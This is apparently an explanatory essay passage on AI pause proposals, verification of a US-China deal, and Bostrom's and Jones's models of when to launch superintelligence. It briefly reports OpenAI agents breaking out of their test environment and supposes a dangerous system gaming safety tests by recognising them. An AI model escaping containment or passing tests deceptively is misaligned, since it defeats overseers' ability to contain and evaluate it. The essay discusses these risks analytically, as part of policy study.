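If negotiation fails, the United States would turn to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Amodei already wants something close to this. He would slow American developers, deny China advanced chips and seek some cooperation with Beijing. But Lifland would try a pause and a deal first. China might drag out the talks while it caught up, so the United States would have to decide when the talks had failed.

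### Is a pause infeasible or undesirable?

Amodei expects China to keep developing AI even if others pause. He also argued in January 2026 that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges on its own from enough data and computing power.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty lacks political will, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign one. They argue that a halt is technically possible, because even a simple recipe for advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and monitor. Political will can change, and Amodei has changed his mind about pacing within a year. But if governments will sign a treaty only once they are frightened, it may come too late.

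His main reason for calling a pause undesirable is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a good objection to one country stopping alone and not resuming. It is much weaker against a verified halt that also binds China, and the AI Futures Project's plan allows the United States to resume if China refuses. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that even before a deal, slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese companies less to copy, because they train models on the outputs of American ones and may steal American algorithms.

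The terms of a deal are harder to settle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept permanent second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Plan A addresses Beijing's objection by letting other countries catch up, but this gives up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

### How a pause could backfire

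Bostrom's timing calculations favour moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before its full release. He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits.

Campaigning for a pause could backfire in several ways, even if no pause follows. If nobody heeds the campaign and no disaster happens, the public will take later warnings less seriously. The campaign could also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and make them compete harder. Some supporters might turn violent, and opinion could become so polarised that legislators can no longer pass careful laws. AI companies might unite in opposition, play down the risks and deprive safety researchers of money and influence. No treaty clause can prevent these effects, but Amodei's call for a slower pace could cause most of them too. Governments already know that AI matters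 strategically, and some company leaders have themselves called for a slowdown.

A pause can also come too early. People who see no benefit from it may then refuse a later one that would have helped. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because nobody knows where the danger begins, and it is easier to recover from stopping too soon than too late. Another risk is that legislators write bad rules that burden useful products and keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the real risk. Lifland's answer is to cap the amount of computing that companies use for AI research, because auditors can count it. He thinks disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough are unavoidable with today's science.

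Much of Bostrom's list concerns work that continues out of sight. Developers might go underground or move to less cooperative countries. If the rules exempt national security, research could shift to the military, with less public oversight, more interest in weapons and perhaps less competent alignment work. That shift could also make a coup easier. Under an international agreement, each country might cheat, expecting to gain while the others comply, and accusations of cheating could themselves cause a conflict. The cautious side's answer to all of these problems is verification. Plan S would have the United States and China check each other's compliance, and Bostrom grants that a well-verified global ban might avoid the shift to the military.

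Other dangers would build up during the pause. A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over what there is. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose reducing the economic harm by moving computers to other work instead of switching them off. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company could then keep earning money from the chips it has committed to buy, though investors who had paid for rapid progress would still lose.

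A pause would also prolong the world's exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced, including those from existing models. Advocates of a pause can't remove this state risk. Scher and colleagues argue only that more capable AI would probably bring at least one new threat that nobody could defend against in time.

Bostrom also fears that if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could apply all that progress at once afterwards, and AI would advance more explosively than if it had never stopped. In the extreme case, the pause would last until a home computer could run a dangerous AI. Plan S restricts research for this reason, but it leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke the treaty could advance AI quickly. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could make that effort take a decade or more, but they chose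 the milder version to keep today's AI in use.

Finally, the enforcement system might outlast its purpose. A body that can inspect every large computing centre and track researchers could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and propose to define them narrowly and share them among countries. They add that the present course could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

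A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone deciding this. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off the plunge. Whoever is in charge when the halt is due to end may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Competition would normally end the delay, but a global ban removes the competition. Plan S's conditions for ending the halt are loose enough to allow indefinite delay. Plan A carries less of this risk because development never stops.

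Bostrom accepts some pauses. He likes the kind in which a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Irving proposes such a pause and adds that a company can define it to suit its own teams, which is far easier than writing a definition for everyone. But Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest computing centres were idle.

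### The facts in dispute

**How many years does alignment need?** Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. Both could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of work halves it. Two years would cut it to 5 percent, but getting below 1 percent would take five. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

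AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because AI weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger AI may not be trustworthy. Neither side has conclusive measurements of how fast the risk falls.

**How long is the lead?** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty. If China joined the pause but nobody enforced it elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, agrees that the lead in research is only a few months, but finds a lead of several years in computing power, with the United States holding about nine times as much as China. He concludes that the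 United States can slow its research without losing its lead while it keeps deploying AI. That supports a slower pace better than a long pause, since a large stock of chips can help a country catch up again only if it ends its pause.

**Can anyone check a deal?** In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because the project would have to progress quickly while staying hidden. A reader of its blog objects that China might cheat anyway, since a deal that slowed the United States would benefit China even if the secret project failed. Full publication of research and the threat to newly built chips would reduce that benefit, but neither would reveal a computing centre that inspectors had never found. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hidden chips matters, rather than their share of the world's total. Without limits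 on research, the number needed for a dangerous project would fall by about two-thirds every year.

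## Calculations of delay for people alive today

Delaying advanced AI could lead to the deaths of people the technology would have saved, but the extra time could also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to estimate both effects, counting only people who are already alive. Most earlier calculations, including his own, also counted future generations.

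Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the small daily risk of death adds up, and the patient probably has only months to live. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient might die first. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the common comparison with Russian roulette because refusing superintelligence, unlike refusing to play roulette, still leaves people to die of age and disease.

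### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without it, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007).

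If a launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 97 percent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The general rule also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Launching now beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before a launch and m₁ is the hazard after a successful one. People have 1/m₀ years left on average at the first hazard and 1/m₁ at the second. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If those averages are 40 and 1,400 years and quality is equal, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. With 60 years left after the launch instead of 1,400, the same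 change in quality would raise the limit from 33 to 67 percent.

These limits are so high partly because the only alternative considered is giving up superintelligence forever. Delay could still be the better choice, just as a patient who would choose a terrible surgeon over no operation might do better to wait for a good one.

### When to launch

In Bostrom's next model, people choose the launch date. Safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion k each year, while people keep dying at the existing rate m₀ until launch.

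To find the best moment, suppose the risk has fallen to p and consider waiting for one more short period, a fraction Δ of a year. Waiting has two benefits. A person gets Δ more years of present-day life, and the risk falls by kpΔ. Since a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, that fall is worth kpΔ/m₁ years. The cost is a chance m₀Δ of dying first and missing the launch, which would have brought (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the benefits equal the cost:

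1 + kp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same answer by a longer route. It writes a person's total expected years as a function of the launch date t, with p₀ as the risk today:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first part of E(t) is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years of life gained if it does. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives p*, the level of risk at which to launch, and the best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/k years. If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

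If the risk is 50 percent today and k = 0.1, the launch should come when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent, which takes about nine and a half years. Launching today would give the average person 700 years, and waiting would give about 900. Bostrom's table of waiting times lists 9.4 years for this case, slightly less because he lowers the risk by exactly 10 percent each year, which makes k about 0.105.

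The formula reproduces the rest of the table except the entry for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, where the table has 14.3 years but the formula gives 31.4. A reader who recoded the model pointed this out in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper.

The same reader worried that the launch would never come, because anyone who reran the model a year later would again find that waiting was better. A fixed delay would have that problem, but under the model the launch happens once the risk falls to a certain level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level.

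Slow progress in safety work favours launching sooner, because the risk falls too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the wait. Suppose that launching now carries a 50 percent risk of failure and that 2.5 percent of people die during a one-year delay. If safety work cuts the risk by a hundredth that year, to 49.5 percent, the chance of a successful launch rises to 50.5 percent, but the average person's chance of living to see one falls from 50 to 49.2 percent (0.975 × 0.505). If safety work instead cuts the risk by a tenth, to 45 percent, the average person's chance rises to 53.6 percent.

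Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon falls low enough to launch. If the starting risk is 50 percent, it is best to launch at once when k is below about 2.4 percent a year. The wait is longest, at a little under ten years, when k is about 8 percent, and it is under four years when the risk halves every year. So in this model, no rate of safety progress justifies waiting more than ten years unless the starting risk is above 50 percent. With no safety progress, p* becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, which is the 97 percent limit again.

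The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start, but the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of a world population of just over 8 billion. Both rates are consistent with people having about 40 years left on average, because most real deaths come late in life, while a constant death rate makes many of them happen earlier.

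With an annual death rate of 0.8 percent instead of 2.5 percent, the launch in the worked example comes after 20 years at about 7 percent risk, rather than after nine and a half years at 19 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the wait grows from eight months to nearly eleven years. These longer waits are somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages. But most of Bostrom's later tables also assume a constant 2.5 percent, so their shorter waits are probably too short.

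### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to a year of life. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it and shows how long people should wait as a result.

| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | Launch now |
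| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | Launch now |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice a normal remaining life, down from 35 times, and the limit for launching now rather than never falls from 97 to 44 percent. The 97 percent limit in the simplest model therefore depends on valuing a year in the 34th century as much as next year.

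A better life after the launch favors launching sooner, because every year of delay is a year spent in the worse world. But this effect is limited. Even if life after success were infinitely good, people would do best to wait while the risk was above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), where ρ is the discount rate. With 3 percent discounting and risk falling 10 percent a year, that threshold is about 34 percent. Above it, safety work raises the chance of success faster than death and discounting reduce the value of success.

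A large enough improvement in quality of life also makes a higher discount rate shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

The last row accounts for people's caution about risk. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends today, although on average they would live just as long as if they didn't play. Bostrom therefore makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before. He gives x years of life the value x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then raises its value by only 67 percent, so the coin toss is a bad bet. This change lengthens most waits,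 but the risk at launch stays high. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, people would still launch when it reaches 20.6 percent.

### Who should be in a hurry

The average does not show that age groups have conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill have less time to wait for safer AI, while the young can wait without much danger. Under his launch rule, with k = 0.1 and a 50 percent risk today, someone with ten years left should want a launch almost immediately. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years, until the risk is about 14 percent.

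Young adults have even less reason to hurry. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so someone who is already a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would gain no immediate protection from a launch. If longevity were all that mattered, they would do best to wait until the risk from launching was tiny or their own death rate began to climb.

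People who are poor or in pain lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds, so a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, tends to favour an earlier launch. Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries are younger on average and so can wait longer. He answers that their youth narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but does not close it. He does not calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

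The best time to launch advanced AI depends on who counts as badly off. If having few years left makes people worse off, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. The "full cup" view holds instead that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer is no great benefit. On that view the launch should come significantly later, because the young could still miss out on the years that the old have already had.

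Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He suspects that extra years after 70 seem worth little because they now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), in which Tsevat and colleagues asked patients how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

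### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that safety work lowers the risk at a constant rate. Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects this work to speed up once researchers can study a superintelligent system and get its help. He therefore treats the time until the system is ready separately from any deliberate pause between then and its full release.

Before the system is ready, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year in his scenarios. Once it is ready, the risk falls at these yearly rates:

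- 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, while researchers make the most obvious repairs;
- 25 percent for the next year;
- 5 or 10 percent for five more years;
- 2 percent after that.

If the system is ready today with a 50 percent risk, and the slower rate applies during the five-year period, the risk falls to 35 percent in under four months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years. Five more years would lower it only to about 20 percent. With discounting, better lives and diminishing value all included, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if the starting risk is 80 percent or more.

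Each pause ends exactly when one of the periods ends. Waiting is best while progress is fast and launching is best once it slows, so the length of the pause is largely set by the assumed length of the burst of progress. Bostrom gives reasons to expect such a burst but has no measurements of its size.

If people can also speed up development, they often should. In one scenario, the system would take 20 years to arrive, and safety work would cut a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year. Bostrom finds that the best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. The risk would then be 26 percent, compared with about 10 percent if people let the 20 years pass and then paused for the best length of time. In the model, the extra risk is worth taking because it avoids two decades of deaths and brings the burst of safety progress sooner.

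Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the pause is easier to choose than the arrival date, which depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. But the pause requires one or more developers to hold back an extremely valuable product. With rivals only months behind, a leading company that pauses alone for even 1.3 years may lose its lead.

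The strategy also assumes that people can study a dangerous system safely, since all the catastrophe risk in the model comes at launch. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before release, and a superintelligence might do so with far worse results. If each month of study carried its own risk, building the system early and pausing for a long time before launch would both be less attractive.

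Bostrom also considers changes in the death rate during the pause. If nearly finished AI helped people make biological weapons or start wars, the ordinary death rate might double. For a system that is ready today with a 20 percent risk, that would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut the death rate to its level after a successful launch, the best pause with an initial risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 years with the discount rate at 1.5 percent.

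### Launching on evidence

Unlike in the earlier models, people in Bostrom's last model don't know the risk. When the system is ready, its risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, each equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, and developers run a new test each time it has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent risk fails the test 40 percent of the time. After each result, developers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the risk levels that best explain the result.

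The first test alone can greatly change developers' estimate of the risk. By the time they run it, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. Their estimate then falls to about 24 percent if the system passes and rises to about 64 percent if it fails. A single pass cannot prove that a system is safe, because a system with a 76 percent risk would pass about one time in four.

Developers who can test a system's safety should follow a rule for when to launch instead of setting a date. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's scenarios, testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario, it doubles the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it cuts the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.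 Testing makes people better off in every scenario, but never by more than 4 percent.

Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. But a dangerous system that recognised the tests would pass them all, and each pass would make developers more confident that it was safe. If developers cannot rule out such behaviour, a pass should count for much less than it does in the model.

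### Leaving out the future

The most common objection is that the calculation leaves out people not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this restriction a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom publish conclusions that favour haste and then tell critics that these conclusions only follow from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for studying this view first and leaving the one that counts future people for a future that may not come.

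In the forum discussion, Bostrom replies that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. It may be one part of a sound moral view, so he wants to know what it implies before combining it with the rest. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but it means the results are only one input to a decision, and they could change completely once other moral considerations are included.

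The best waiting times become much longer if people would give up some life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, according to a calculation by the reader who recoded the model. If they would give up a tenth, the wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year grows from eight months to 11 years. Each person's expected life drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. If people would give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. Life expectancy changes slowly around its best point, so even slight concern for later generations justifies a long delay. The reader chose the sacrifices for illustration, and nobody has shown how much people would give up.

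Another commenter, Habryka, points out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's existence on a small chance of immortality. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, any gamble with a better than 3 percent chance of success is worth taking under the go/no-go rule. If an earlier generation had taken such a gamble, the people alive today would probably not exist.

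### What living people care about

People who care only about those alive today can still value things other than years of life. Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in the same discussion that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replies that concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. On understanding the world, he says that most people already live among devices they cannot explain, and that AI might explain them. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to the separate analysis he has not written.

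The last reply is the weakest. A living person who wants humanity to continue loses something if it ends, so a calculation about living people should include that wish. Leaving it out turns a person-affecting view into a narrower one about each person's own lifespan and comfort. The reply about families is better, but it covers only existing relatives. People who hope to have children also lose that chance if a launch fails.

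The model also includes no outcome worse than death. Another forum reader argues that AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. A person might rationally prefer to die an ordinary death at 80. Any chance of such servitude lowers the risk that people should accept.

### Is 97 percent a licence?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that policymakers might take the paper literally. He expects that most people would refuse an offer of a thousand years of life if it came with a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also notes that the paper does not mention consent.

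The surgery analogy fails on this point because a heart patient risks only their own life, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the odds. He expects the real decision about superintelligence to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and he wants to help people influence them. This is a reason to do the analysis, but it does not settle whose preferences should count when people disagree.

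The reader who recoded the model also tests the 97 percent limit with a different offer, in which 97 percent of humanity is killed for certain and the other 3 percent get 1,400 years each. The formula gives this the same value as Bostrom's version, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the average lifespan is the same. Almost everyone would find the offer monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should find Bostrom's version even worse, since it probably leaves no survivors.

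Bostrom replies that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and the later models include some of the factors it omits. He also says that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. In his view, the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, partly because a real pause could backfire in ways the models don't cover.

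Bostrom's paper is less careful in places. Its abstract concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and Habryka complains that the paper presents the surgery analogy as the right one without adding "on this moral view". Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to support acceleration in general, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Where the extra years come from

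The benefits in these models depend on a medical revolution that has not happened yet. Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. A forum reader suspects that picking a million years would have made immediate launch the best choice in almost every case.

The exact lifespan after a successful launch hardly matters once it is large. In the worked example, with a 50 percent risk and k = 0.1, an infinite lifespan would raise the risk at which people should launch only from 19.4 to 20 percent. But if a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, they should wait 20 years, until the risk was under 7 percent. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would give someone aged 30 about 120 more years, which implies a wait of about 13 years and a launch at 13 percent. The calculation therefore requires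 a large fall in death rates, but not near-immortality.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Other readers question this assumption, because wealth and nationality limit access to medicine now. Suppose only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. Average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the go/no-go rule would still allow a 77 percent risk, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but he doesn't examine that question in the paper.

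Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Progress against ageing without superintelligence would mean people lose less by waiting, as in the scenario where death rates fall during the pause. A reader objects that Bostrom works out the effects of such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is in the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, but notes that progress has been slow. He still ranks it above cryonics, the freezing of people after death in case later medicine can revive them. He thinks today's cryonic methods may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up, and he expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily.

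AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which Bostrom takes as another reason to pause late. He also says that if people were safe from both ordinary death and the collapse of civilisation, a much slower and more cautious pace would be better even if only people alive today counted.

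## Calculations that count future generations and growth

On an impersonal view, future people count too, and they could vastly outnumber people alive today. Economists have also considered the faster income growth that advanced AI might bring, and have calculated how much danger would be worth accepting for it.

### The cost of a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might draw enough energy from each star for 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could therefore power about 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Counting only biological people, and assuming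 10¹⁰ of them around each star, Bostrom still estimated a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to justify moving as fast as possible. A delay loses only the first part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom writes that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

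The number of lives makes no difference to this comparison, because it multiplies both losses equally. The result depends on how long the future lasts and whether later years count in full. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about a year of waiting. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting when comparing people's welfare. The future would also be short if humanity stayed in danger. With a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average, and a one-point reduction in risk would justify waiting about ten years.

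### When to launch if only survival matters

Civilisation could also end during the delay, for example in a nuclear war. In 2021 Binder published a timing rule for this situation, and Bostrom calls the rule "minimalist". Its only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity gets through the transition to superintelligence.

Each year of waiting makes a launch more likely to succeed, but also carries a background risk that humanity goes extinct first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of success exceeds this risk. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year and a launch today would have a 90 percent chance of success, another year of safety work has to raise that chance to at least 90.09 percent.

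If safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion k each year, people should launch when the risk reaches

p* = h / (h + k)

This is almost the same as the launch rule from Bostrom's calculation for living people, but it uses the hazard of extinction instead of each person's own chance of dying. The extinction hazard is probably much smaller, so the wait is longer.

Suppose a launch today carries a 50 percent risk, k is 0.1 and h is 0.1 percent. The best time to launch is in 39 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Humanity then has a 95 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Launching after nine and a half years, the best time for the average living person in Bostrom's model, lowers that chance to 80 percent. But at the death rate in that model, more than 60 percent of the people alive today would die during the 39-year wait.

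Both h and k are guesses. If h is 1 percent, the launch should come after 17 years, when its risk has fallen to 9 percent. If h is 0.1 percent but safety work lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, the wait grows to 170 years. Even so, the rule does not support a permanent ban. With any constant hazard, a civilisation that never launches eventually dies out, so even a very dangerous launch offers a better chance of long-term survival.

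### Lives that never begin, and futures not worth having

Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist lose nothing. Bostrom adds that our choices affect which sperm meets which egg, so two policies usually lead to different sets of future people. Neither policy makes any of those people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

His 2003 paper also argues that, on this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive today if none of them will live to enjoy a settled galaxy. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but does not override everything else. If some people alive today might live that long, they have reason to want both speed and safety. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that any of them will below 1 percent.

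Another objection is that humanity could survive and still have a bad future. Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think present lives are. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people survive but have no influence over it. The reference entry *astronomical waste* also distinguishes delayed expansion into space from expansion that fails or is "flawed".

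If surviving futures are merely less good than Bostrom hopes, patience is still worthwhile, because delay and extinction would both lose less value. But it becomes more important to improve the future as well as secure it. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving future has a 50 percent chance of being good. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the chance of a good future, while raising the chance that a surviving future is good by one point adds 0.9. If surviving futures would contain more misery than happiness on average, preventing extinction would do harm on this calculation. Bostrom assumes the opposite, so his argument cannot rule this out.

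### How much danger is extra income worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies a more familiar benefit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run an AI that makes people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. The planner should stop when

v = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra income does less for them. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v reaches 10.

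How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction.

If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling of 7 in Jones's units. An average American is now at 6, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

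With δ at 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts the AI in any of these cases, because g/δ is only 5. When γ is 1, this changes the best plan from 40 years of AI to none. Nobody has measured δ, and Jones says both values are "completely made up".

Jones adds that poorer people have reason to accept more risk. With γ at 2 and δ at 2 percent, his formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a total risk of 10 percent.

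In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
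| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, but halving the death rate changes it greatly. The ceiling on well-being does not limit the value of extra years of life, and Jones notes that those years are "in the same units" as the risk of death. The case for a dangerous launch therefore depends mostly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's calculation for living people.

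Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar divide when the danger rises with consumption. If γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. A common estimate of γ in macroeconomics is about 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a risk limit of 10 percent for an AI that brings 10 percent growth and no medical benefit. But economists estimate γ from ordinary differences in income, which may reveal little about people 55 times as rich.

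Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the risk that Jones calculates as acceptable. He lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no effect on mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. It rises because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner values every additional life.

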